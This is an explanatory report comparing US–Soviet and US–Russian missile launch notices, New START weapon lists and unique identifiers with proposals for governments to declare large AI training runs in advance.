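# Missile launch notices, data exchanges and telemetry sharing as models for declaring AI training runs in advance

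## What missile notices were for, and why they are proposed for AI training

Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have told each other in advance when they planned to launch a long-range ballistic missile. Under two later treaties, START I and New START, they also exchanged lists of their strategic weapons and recordings of the measurements that their missiles broadcast in test flights. The launch notices were meant to keep the other side from mistaking a test for an attack, and they did not prevent any tests. Some researchers and policy writers now want a similar practice for artificial intelligence, in which a developer or its government would announce a very large training run, the computation that produces an AI model, before it begins.

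### Why a missile test can look like an attack

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies from land to a target more than 5,500 kilometres away. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from under the sea. The rocket engines of both burn for the first few minutes, and the payload then coasts, mostly through space, towards its target. An ICBM takes roughly half an hour to travel between the United States and Russia, but an SLBM fired from near the target country's coast can take much less.

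Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines and radars then track its flight, but neither can distinguish a nuclear warhead from a dummy. Identifying the type of missile does not show whether the launch is a test or an attack, because tests are often meant to check that weapons already in service still work. The direction of flight helps once the radars have followed the missile for a while, but by then some of the time for a decision has gone. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notices, traces the problem to the arrival of long-range missiles, which cut the time leaders had to judge a warning and so raised the risk of rapid, unintended escalation.

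On 25 January 1995 a harmless research rocket set off an alarm in Russia. Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, according to the Nuclear Museum. The one they sent up that day to study the northern lights, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much bigger than the earlier ones and about the size of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched ballistic missile. *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, recounts that Russian officers at the Olenegorsk radar station saw an object whose altitude and distance fitted a Trident II. Norway had notified the Russian authorities of the rocket campaign, according to the University of Oslo's Oslo Nuclear Project, but the crew on duty did not know what they were looking at. The 1988 agreement did not cover Norwegian research rockets, but the episode shows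 that in any system of notices, the message has to reach the people watching the screen before the launch.

Neither superpower was going to give up testing. Both launched missiles from time to time to test them, train crews and maintain reliability, according to a White House statement from the day the agreement was signed (Reagan Library, 1988). Giving notice did not restrict these launches. If Soviet officers mistook an American test for an attack, their retaliation would hit Americans, so Washington had a selfish reason to announce its own launches, and Moscow had the same reason to announce Soviet ones. Negotiators had already drafted very similar language on launch notices for START. In May 1988 they took that language out, made it a separate agreement and signed it within weeks, three years before they finished START.

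### START I and New START

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, on 31 July 1991. It was in force from 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009. Each side could keep 1,600 delivery vehicles, meaning long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 6,000 warheads, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 in 1991, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's treaty summary, *START I*. The two governments checked on each other partly through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars, listening posts and similar instruments that work from a distance without the other side's help. START I forbade interference with these instruments and added inspections, a full exchange of data every six months and a ban, with a few exceptions, on encrypting the signals from test missiles.

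New START took effect on 5 February 2011 with lower limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists them as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The treaty kept the lists and the notices but reduced the sharing of flight measurements to at most five launches a year for each side, since it no longer restricted new types of missile.

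Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but promised to keep announcing its test launches, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. No negotiations on a successor were under way when the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) appeared in December. The 1988 launch agreement is a separate document with no end date, and it has outlasted both treaties.

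### What an AI training run is

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are close to random at the start of training. The computer gives the model a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats these steps with the next batch. A training run is this whole computation, from the first batch to the finished or substantially improved model.

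Developers usually start with pre-training on a very large, general body of data. Post-training then shapes the model's abilities and conduct, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on large pre-training runs but acknowledges that states may later need to address post-training and inference, the everyday running of a finished model. A training run is therefore less clearly defined than a missile launch. A missile leaves its silo at one moment, but a developer can stop a run, resume it, or start another from a saved copy.

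The usual measure of a run's size is the number of FLOP it takes. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. For the common kind of language model there is a rule of thumb for pre-training:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which the software cuts the text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction from each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens thus needs about 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.)

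A single specialised AI chip would need about 8,000 years for the run if it sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a plausible round figure that allows for time spent waiting for data. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days and 25,000 in nearly four months. Large runs take weeks or months because adding chips is expensive and shortens the run only up to a point. Each adjustment of the parameters starts from the result of the one before, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so beyond some point more chips mean more waiting. A developer who could halve the time by doubling the number of chips may also prefer to spend the money on a larger model.

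The chips sit in data centers, buildings that house computers together with their power supply, cooling and network connections. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, Daley (2026) describes a training cluster of thousands of chips as a physical industrial installation and a large run as a reasonably visible industrial event. The run needs electricity and coordination as well as chips, and it can produce evidence before the model is complete. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that developers plan and carry out internal checks before starting such an expensive and lengthy undertaking. A developer therefore normally knows about a large run well before it starts and has time to announce it.

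### The case for announcing a run

A government that hears of a rival's large run before it starts is less likely to be surprised by the result. It also has weeks or months to ask questions, prepare defences or negotiate before there is a model to copy, steal or deploy. According to Daley, a system that finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model supplies "information, not a warning".

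Notice of a training run would serve a different purpose from notice of a missile test. An officer who receives a launch notice learns that the object on the radar can be ignored, while a government that receives a training notice learns that something may deserve its attention. The notice does not make the coming model any less capable. The mutual benefit is also less certain. A country that announces a missile test protects itself from a mistaken counterattack, but one that announces a training run may only be telling a competitor how far it has got. For this reason, Daley's argument for reciprocal warning applies only where both sides expect development to continue and neither believes that a small lead will turn into lasting dominance.

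The comparison still has some merit where rivals are guessing at each other's progress and may overestimate it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI development, recommends that the United States and China share information to help each judge whether the other is approaching dangerous systems and to lay the diplomatic ground for later verification. What the two governments have agreed so far falls short of this. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). Messages about incidents are sent after the event, and the announcement does not oblige either country to declare a training run.

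### Notice, lists, records and permission

Proposals for AI often fail to distinguish between four practices that the missile agreements kept separate or left out. The practices differ in what they reveal, when they reveal it, and how much they burden the party that accepts them.

An advance notice is a message that gives the time and place of an event before it happens. The 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of each ICBM or SLBM launch, and the side that receives the notice has no right to object. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model.

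A standing list covers equipment whether or not it is in use. Under START I, the parties exchanged the numbers and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with diagrams of the bases and factories. Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), explains that each state checked the other's list against national technical means, such as satellite images, and against what its inspectors found. *The Closing Window* suggests an AI equivalent in which states tell each other where their major data centers are. A rival could use such a list to estimate how large a training run the country could carry out, but not to learn whether one was planned.

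Technical records concern the event itself. A test missile transmits telemetry, such as measurements of its acceleration and the performance of its stages, and the START treaties gave the other side access to some or all of it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which covers devices that could be built into AI hardware to support claims about how it is used, lists comparable facts about a training run: the amount of computation and data used, the number of model parameters, and the evaluations the developer ran and their results. Most of this information becomes available only during or after the run, so it can show whether a notice was truthful but cannot replace one.

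A permission requirement lets someone else block an activity, and the US–Soviet agreements offer little precedent for one. START I did ban some tests outright, such as flights with more warheads than the treaty allowed for that missile, but a party did not need permission for a lawful test. The closer parallel is the approval that national regulators require before a rocket launch, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites as a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would apply the same principle between states. It would require explicit approval from inspectors for training runs above one size and ban those above a higher limit.

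A notice requirement can lead to stricter controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* presents notice as a first phase that could lead to mandatory risk assessments and eventually to preapproval. Under the UN board's scheme, companies that supply computing power would verify a developer's notice before granting access to their chips, which the board says could support a licensing system. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and takes this as a reason to start small. A government or company that fears the last step could take it as a reason to refuse the first. Launch notices offer some reassurance, since they are still only notices after almost four decades. Alberque and colleagues report that two agreements made in 2000 would have added a joint warning center and a much broader notification system, but neither agreement went into operation.

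Daley's test case is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that would require more than notice but less than permission. Neither country could start a training run above a set amount of computation without first declaring it to the other, and the run would have to be monitored. Neither government would need the other's consent.

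## Advance notice of a missile launch: the 1988 agreement

US Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the launch notice agreement in Moscow on 31 May 1988, and it took effect the same day. It has six articles and is well under a thousand words long. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* reproduces the text and gives a short history of how the two governments reached it.

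### What the six articles require

The main requirement, in Article I, is that each country give the other at least 24 hours' notice of "any launch" of an ICBM or SLBM, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments had agreed to set up eight months earlier.

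On paper, the duty to give notice covers missiles fired in war as well as tests, although nobody would expect an attacker to comply. A notice is reassuring partly because a government planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to name the day and place in advance. It could still announce a test and use it as cover for something else. The declared impact area offers some protection, because radar crews who have tracked a missile for long enough can estimate where it will come down and compare the result with the notice. A missile heading somewhere else, or a second missile that nobody had announced, would not match.

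Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days from the launch date it gives, so a notice that names 10 June covers a launch through 13 June. If the launch is delayed within that period or cancelled, neither side has to send another message. A longer delay requires a new notice. Weather and technical faults often delay launches, so this rule saves both centers from handling frequent corrections. However, the receiving side may not learn whether a test that hasn't happened was cancelled or only delayed. This matters little for missiles, because a launch that doesn't happen causes no alarm. A cancellation notice would be more useful for an AI training run, because a rival might already have begun to react to the original notice.

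Under Article III, notice of a launch from land, including a test of a submarine missile from a ground site, must identify the launch area. Notice of a launch from a submarine need only name a sea or bay, or one quadrant of an ocean, defined as a ninety-degree sector covering about a quarter of it. Submarines survive by staying hidden, and neither navy was likely to report a boat's position a day ahead. Every notice must use geographic coordinates to specify the impact area, giving either the boundary points of a zone or the center and radius of a circle. The side giving notice decides how large that area is, so it can avoid drawing a small circle that might hint at the accuracy its engineers expect. But a very large area would be of little help to a radar crew.

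Under the remaining articles, the two governments consult about problems and amendments "as mutually agreed", so neither can force a meeting. The agreement does not change their duties under other agreements. It has no end date, and either side can leave on 12 months' written notice without giving a reason. It does not provide for inspections, penalties or a body to settle disputes.

A notice does not have to include the purpose of the launch, the type of missile, its payload, the number of warheads, the hour of launch or any measure of performance. Nor does the launching side have to report afterwards what happened. The notice for a routine check of an old missile could therefore look exactly like the notice for the first flight of a new one. (START I later required the missile's type and some details about its telemetry.)

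These omissions made the agreement easy to accept. The other side would learn nearly everything in a notice from its own satellites and radars within about half an hour of the launch, so the launching side gives away only a day's warning. Notice of a training run would probably disclose more, because a rival can photograph a data center from space but cannot tell from the picture which computation has just started inside.

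### From some launches to all of them

Washington and Moscow had been writing rules about launch notices since 1971, and each rule left something out.

| Agreement | Launches covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Accident Measures Agreement, 1971 | Planned launches that leave national territory in the direction of the other party | Tests within a country's own territory, or in another direction |
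| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Launches that endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas | Any duty to say that the danger is a missile |
| SALT II, 1979, never ratified | Multiple ICBM launches, and single ICBM launches that leave national territory | Single ICBM launches within national territory, and all SLBMs |
| Launch notice agreement, 1988 | All ICBM and SLBM launches | Ballistic missiles of shorter range, and cruise missiles |

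In the first talks on limiting strategic arms, Alberque and colleagues recount, Soviet negotiators asked for safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action against attacks by third countries, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans instead proposed the launch notices that became the 1971 rule. The resulting agreement also requires each side to tell the other immediately about unexplained nuclear incidents and interference with warning systems. But the Soviet Union did not have to announce test flights within its own territory, which was large enough for flights of thousands of kilometres.

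The 1972 agreement grew out of years of harassment between the two navies. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed while flying low past the American aircraft carrier USS Essex off Norway. Under the agreement, each side warns pilots and sailors three to five days ahead to keep out of a marked zone for a set time. An intelligence analyst might guess that the zone is closed for a missile test, but the side issuing the warning does not have to confirm it.

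SALT II, the second treaty from the arms limitation talks, would have gone a little further. President Jimmy Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so its launch notice clause never entered into force, although the clause had nothing to do with the invasion.

In November 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed advance notice of all test launches of ICBMs, SLBMs and land-based intermediate-range ballistic missiles, whatever their direction. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss such measures separately from a finished arms treaty. By the end of 1983 a separate dispute over intermediate-range missiles in Europe had halted all talks.

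Five years later the Soviet Union accepted the separation it had refused. The United States proposed a separate agreement at a meeting of foreign ministers in mid-May 1988. According to the White House statement in the Reagan Library, the Soviet side agreed on a Sunday and handed over its own draft. The ministers signed two days later. The agreement did not mention intermediate-range missiles. The two countries had promised to destroy all their land-based missiles of that class in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, so presumably neither expected to have any launches of them to announce.

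The START talks produced a similar measure the following year. The agreement of 23 September 1989 on strategic exercises requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers. Notices go through the same centers, and the agreement, like the one on launches, is still in force.

### How a notice travels

The original proposal for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers was more ambitious than what was built. In 1983 a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centers that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, keep the two governments in touch if terrorists obtained a nuclear weapon, and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. Two events that autumn strengthened the group's case. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and a few weeks later its warning system falsely reported five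 American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the alarm to his superiors.

The agreement that the two governments signed on 15 September 1987 set up only a secure channel for messages that other agreements require. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had narrowed the plan to limit the influence of Congress. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, point instead to CIA reports from the talks, which say that the Americans suggested several functions but the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters alone. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she relied on this system and has reason to value it.

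The American center is part of the State Department, and its Russian counterpart is part of the defence ministry. When Russia plans a launch, its center sends a notice to Washington, where staff on duty day and night translate it immediately and distribute it to the agencies that need it. The American center sends notices of American launches to its Russian counterpart. Both governments approved the format and type of message in advance, so no minister has to make a phone call each time. The operators also test the line every two hours, with a person at each end, so they should discover a broken link well before they need it for a launch notice.

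Launch notices are a small part of the American center's message traffic. The center exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. In 2022, it sent 1,182 and received 891 under New START alone. It now exchanges messages with Russia and more than 50 other partners under 13 treaties and agreements, on subjects including conventional forces, chemical weapons and cyber incidents. Launch notices therefore go through an office that has other work every day, and its staff would quickly notice if the messages stopped.

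The channel can also carry messages that no agreement requires. After the terrorist attacks on 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces. The Pentagon's direct link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the center to tell Moscow about the higher alert and explain that it was not directed at Russia.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centers have prevented a nuclear crisis. The centers can deliver a message quickly and reliably, but its effect depends on who reads it and how they react.

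### The record since 1988

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the launch notices. Both governments keep most compliance information confidential, so this finding depends largely on official statements and the absence of complaints. That absence is some evidence, because the two countries have repeatedly accused each other of violating New START and either would have had a motive to publicise a missed launch notice. A full count of the notices would be better evidence, but the American center's published message totals for 2017 to 2022 don't list the 1988 agreement separately.

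The practice continued through the invasion of Ukraine. When President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special duty regime" at the start of the war in 2022, the United States postponed an ICBM test. Washington apparently did not want to rely on a notice alone then. In April Russia tested a new heavy ICBM, the Sarmat. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said Russia had "properly notified" Washington and the launch was no surprise, the German broadcaster DW reported. New START was still fully in operation and had its own rules on notices, so we can learn little from the episode about how the 1988 agreement would fare alone.

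Russia's suspension of New START in February 2023 is more informative. Russia stopped sending the notices that only New START required but, by its own account, kept its promise to announce launches. An April 2025 State Department compliance report, which Alberque and colleagues quote, says the launch and exercise agreements are still in force "independent of New START".

Most evidence about launch notices since New START expired in February 2026 comes from Moscow. Russia tested Sarmat again on 12 May, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Russia had "of course" notified the United States and other countries. AFP's *Russia tests long-range missile after US nuclear treaty expires* (2026) attributed the claim to the Kremlin.

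In August the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. The Russian foreign ministry called the appeal muddled and legally unsound. According to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), it added that the appeal did not concern Russia, which already exchanged such notices with the United States. The ministry defended the existing arrangement while attacking an American initiative, which suggests that it saw some value in the notices. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a briefing dated 19 November, also records that Russian officials have restated their commitment to launch notices. The United States has proposed extending the practice to Britain, France and China but has not won agreement.

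### The Oreshnik launch of November 2024

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, Oreshnik, at a defence factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried no nuclear warhead. Russia had warned the United States shortly before "through nuclear risk reduction channels", according to the Pentagon's deputy spokeswoman, Sabrina Singh (Kyiv Independent, *Russia pre-notified US of 'Oreshnik' missile strike before attack on Dnipro*).

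Peskov said the next day that Russia had no duty to give notice because Oreshnik was an intermediate-range missile. Russia had sent an automated message 30 minutes before the launch, according to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. Two days later, in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*, he said Russia had acted responsibly by giving the warning voluntarily.

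He appears to have been right about the law, because the 1988 agreement covers only ICBMs and SLBMs. Russia has an interest in placing the missile's range below the 5,500-kilometre line, but *The Return of the IRBM* (Degtyarev, 2024), an analysis for the Open Nuclear Network, also classes Oreshnik as intermediate-range. If the missile had counted as an ICBM, a 30-minute warning would have broken the 24-hour rule. Alberque and colleagues mention the episode in their account of Russian compliance, but it is better evidence that the channel works than that Russia keeps the agreement.

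Reagan's 1982 proposal covered intermediate-range missiles, although it referred to test launches. The 1988 agreement left these missiles out when both countries were about to destroy theirs under the INF Treaty. That treaty collapsed in 2019 and the missiles came back, but nobody had amended the list of launches that require notice.

Russia still had the usual selfish reason to send the warning, since American sensors would detect a ballistic missile whatever its legal category. Half an hour was enough for the warning to reach American officers, but it would have given Ukraine very little time to prepare if Washington had passed it on. A full day's notice of a real attack would have helped the target prepare, which is one reason to doubt that states will ever apply the 24-hour rule to missiles they use in war.

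### Where the Norwegian notice went in 1995

Following an established procedure, Norway gave the Russian foreign ministry notice of the research rocket that alarmed Russian radar crews in 1995. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the message never reached the defence ministry or the people who ran the early-warning system, for reasons that remain unknown. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. For several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases", the portable equipment Russia's leaders can use to authorise a strike.

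Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would probably have reached the people who needed it if Norway had sent it through the Russian risk reduction center. This is plausible, because the center is inside the defence ministry, so the message would have avoided the handover that failed. But someone in the ministry would still have had to alert the radar station. The 1988 agreement obliges the launching side to send a notice but does not oblige the receiving side to do anything with it. A government that received notice of a foreign training run would face the same problem if the message went to diplomats who did not know which experts needed to see it.

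### The joint center that never opened

After the Norwegian scare and other signs of decay in the Russian military, the two governments looked for something stronger than launch notices. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced a plan in Moscow on 2 September 1998. The Clinton administration's *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches* (1998) proposed a continuous exchange of data from both countries' warning systems, possibly at a jointly run center, and a wider system of launch notices that other states could join.

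A notice is the launching side's own account of what it intends to do. At a joint center, Russian and American officers could have compared the Russian radar picture with what American sensors had detected. This might have helped when no notice had arrived, or when one had arrived but had not reached the right people.

On 4 June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum to set up the Joint Data Exchange Center. Under the terms Alberque and colleagues describe, the center would operate around the clock in Moscow with 16 Americans and 19 Russians, plus 62 Russian support staff. It would open one year after the memorandum entered into force and run for ten years, with possible five-year extensions. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice.

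The exchange would grow in three phases. The first would cover only American and Russian ICBMs and SLBMs. The second would add ballistic missiles that the warning systems detected flying farther than 1,500 kilometres or higher than 500 kilometres, and the third would lower the distance threshold to 500 kilometres. The exchange would also cover some launches by other countries. For each missile, the data would include the time and area of launch, its general class, its initial direction, and the time and area of impact.

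A second memorandum, for a Pre- and Post-Launch Notification System, followed on 16 December 2000. It required notice of every space launch and of any ballistic missile that flew more than 500 kilometres and rose above 500 kilometres, which would have covered many of the intermediate-range missiles left out of the 1988 agreement. Notice had to arrive between 24 hours and 30 days before the start of a four-day launch window. A government could extend the window with one hour's warning, and a single notice could cover several launches. Within 48 hours of a launch, the government had to send a second message reporting that it had taken place. The 1988 agreement doesn't require a second message, so the receiving side has to rely on its own sensors to learn whether an announced missile flew.

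Talks on carrying out the two memoranda stalled in 2001, when George W. Bush succeeded Clinton and gave priority to missile defence. The two sides also disagreed about money, taxes and liability for damage. Russia then refused to start the notification system while the United States was building missile defences with its NATO allies in Europe. Negotiators tried again under Barack Obama but made little progress, and both governments dropped the effort after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

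Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones fail for lack of shared security interests. The history fits that conclusion but does not settle which feature of the 2000 plan made it fail. The plan demanded more disclosure than the 1988 agreement, but it also needed a building, staff, a budget and a further agreement on how to run it, and each of these gave the two governments something new to argue about. The 1988 agreement used existing centers and took effect on signature, so neither side could later hold it back to win concessions elsewhere. Russia was able to hold back the notification system of December 2000, and did so to press its objections to missile defence.

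## Numbered weapons and regular data exchanges under New START

A government can soon tell from its own sensors whether an announced missile flew, but missiles that haven't been launched are harder to track. They spend years in silos, submarines or storage buildings. An analyst who sees a canister at a base in May and a similar one at a depot in June can't tell from the photographs whether there are two missiles or one. New START therefore required a permanent number on every long-range missile and heavy bomber. Each side had to tell the other where each numbered weapon was assigned and report any change.

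### From totals to an account

If the two governments had exchanged only a few totals, the declarations would have been hard to check. Suppose Russia had declared 500 missiles and American analysts had found 480. The analysts might have counted some missiles twice from separate photographs, and nobody could have identified which missiles made up the difference.

Under New START, each side had to give the other a full list of its weapons covered by the treaty within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force in February 2011. Neither side had to accept the other's first list as true. Each side then had to report nearly every change within five days and replace the whole list every six months, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the official American commentary prepared for the Senate. If a base had 30 missiles in March and later notices reported two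 arrivals and one departure, the September list had to show 31.

The treaty also brought the declared figures closer to what an outsider could count. START I counted every deployed missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads. In the last START I exchange, in July 2009, the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads, although the Pentagon put the number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). Under New START, each side declared the warheads actually mounted on its missiles, so inspecting a single missile could show that a declaration was wrong. Each bomber still counted as one warhead, because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers.

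### The March and September lists

The first six-month period began on 1 March 2011, so the lists described each side's forces at the start of every March and September. Each side had 30 days to deliver its list through the risk reduction centers.

The lists covered ICBMs, SLBMs, the launchers for both, and heavy bombers. For each base, they gave the numbers of deployed and non-deployed items and the number of warheads on the deployed ones. They also named the places where these weapons could be, including factories, test ranges, and sites for repair, storage, training and the destruction of old missiles. A technical section recorded features such as the length and diameter of each type of missile, so that inspectors could confirm a missile's type by measuring it.

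A missile counted as deployed while it was in an operational launcher. If a crew took it out for maintenance, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed, and their owner had to notify the other side within five days. The treaty limited deployed missiles and the total number of launchers, but not spare missiles. Each side still had to list its spares, because otherwise it could have built up an unreported stock to load into empty launchers in a crisis.

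The database often listed weapons at their home bases even when they were elsewhere. A bomber visiting another airfield was listed as "based" at its home airfield and "located" at the one it was visiting. A submarine in a shipyard stayed on its home port's list, partly because neither side wanted inspectors in its shipyards. Mobile launchers could leave their bases, and the treaty did not restrict where they went. The American commentary calls this stabilising, because a missile that an enemy cannot find is likely to survive a first strike. The lists therefore helped each side count the other's submarines and mobile missiles without helping it target them.

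The public saw very little of this data. The two governments could publish each other's overall totals for the three quantities that the treaty limited: deployed missiles and bombers, deployed warheads, and deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Geographic coordinates, site diagrams and the numbers on individual weapons stayed confidential unless both sides agreed to release them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011) reproduces an early public release, which listed 822 deployed missiles and bombers for the United States. Readers could see that the country was still above the limit of 700 that it had to meet by 2018, but they could not check whether the figures for a particular base added up.

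Other countries could also use the New START format. *A New START Model for Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, contains model reports in that format for all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Britain, China and France. Persuading a government to submit a real report would be much harder than writing a model one.

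### A number for every missile

The treaty defined a unique identifier as a non-repeating combination of letters and digits. The country that owned a weapon chose its identifier and applied it with its own technology, in any size. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* forbade changing the identifier later.

Each missile carried its number on the first stage, the large bottom section that lifts the rest off the ground. For missiles transported in pieces, the treaty counted the first stage as the missile, so a country could not lower its count by taking missiles apart. If a missile was kept in a launch canister, the owner had to repeat the number on the canister. Once a crew loaded the missile, the same number had to appear on or beside the launcher. Inspectors could then read it without opening anything, from a spot their hosts chose.

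Each side included the numbers in its data and in its change notices. A notice that a base had gained a missile therefore had to identify the missile. The other side could then look up where that missile had been before and check whether the two records agreed.

The numbers also allowed each side to build up a history of individual weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) quotes a report in which a Senate committee expected the United States to learn, over time, the deployment and maintenance routine of each Russian missile and bomber. For example, an analyst who knows that a base usually has two missiles in maintenance will notice when it has none.

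START I had used such numbers more sparingly. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to that treaty, required them only on ICBMs for mobile launchers. This made sense at the time because a satellite can photograph a fixed silo repeatedly, but it can miss a missile on a truck or photograph it in two places. Mobile missiles that existed when the two presidents signed START I in 1991 needed a number only on the canister. Those that left the factory later needed one on the first stage as well, and the owner had to declare which canister number belonged with which missile. That made it harder to put a second missile into a canister the other side had already counted.

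The START I numbers were also outside the main database. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, the equivalent American commentary on START I, explains that the parties had to send them in a separate notice because the database had no category for them. New START extended the numbers to silo missiles, submarine missiles and bombers, so one set of records could cover the whole force.

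### Notices between the lists

The US Department of Defense has published the forms for these messages, and they leave little room for free text. Each one has a code for the sending country, the year, a serial number and the form number. A change notice also gives the type of weapon, the place, the date, the identifier, the change in the number of items and the new total. If an earlier message led to the event, the sender has to cite that message.

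| Event | When the notice was due |
|---|---|
| A solid-fuelled missile leaves a factory | At least 48 hours before |
| An item arrives, leaves, or changes between deployed and non-deployed | Within 5 days after |
| A bomber visits another place | Once the visit has lasted more than 24 hours |
| A country plans to convert or destroy an item | At least 30 days before work starts |
| Conversion or destruction starts | Within 5 days after |
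| Conversion or destruction ends | Within 5 days after |
| A country sets its conversions and eliminations for the year | Within the first 20 days of the year |

New START kept the 1988 agreement's requirement for a separate notice of each missile launch. A launch also removed a missile from the country's inventory, so the country had to report that change too.

Most of these messages described something that had already happened. Notices came in advance mainly where the other side might want to watch. The 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory gave American analysts time to point a satellite at the gate, and the 30 days' notice before a missile was destroyed gave them time to plan. Ordinary movements had to be reported within five days, whereas START I had required notice of a completed transfer between facilities within 48 hours. The longer deadline made reporting easier, but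 it also meant that each side's picture of the other's forces could be several days out of date.

In 2022 the two centers exchanged an average of between five and six New START messages a day. Most of them presumably reported routine events, such as a missile going in for maintenance. That regularity was useful because a reader who sees hundreds of such messages learns what a normal month looks like.

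### The life of missile 4417

In a hypothetical example, Russia builds a solid-fuelled ICBM, gives it the number 4417 and sends it to a base that already has 27 deployed missiles, four spares and an empty launcher. Nothing else at the base changes.

| Date | Event | Message due | Deployed at base | Non-deployed at base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2012 | 4417 leaves the factory | Exit notice by 8 March | 27 | 4 |
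| 20 March 2012 | 4417 arrives at the base | Change notice by 25 March | 27 | 5 |
| 2 April 2012 | A crew loads 4417 into the launcher | Change notice by 7 April | 28 | 4 |
| 1 September 2012 | The six-month period has ended | Full list by 30 September | 28 | 4 |
| 3 May 2021 | A crew takes 4417 out of the launcher | Change notice by 8 May | 27 | 5 |
| 1 July 2021 | 4417 arrives at a destruction site | Change notice by 6 July | 27 | 4 |
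| 15 July 2021 | Workers start to destroy 4417 | Notice of intent by 15 June, start notice by 20 July | 27 | 4 |
| 22 July 2021 | Workers finish | Completion notice by 27 July | 27 | 4 |

The missile is added to the record when it leaves the factory. It then spends ten days in transit, assigned to no base; the treaty allows up to 30. At the end of the missile's life, workers might burn out the propellant and cut the empty motor case in two. After giving notice that this work is complete, Russia must leave the pieces in the open for 60 days so that satellites can photograph them. American inspectors may visit during the first 30 days.

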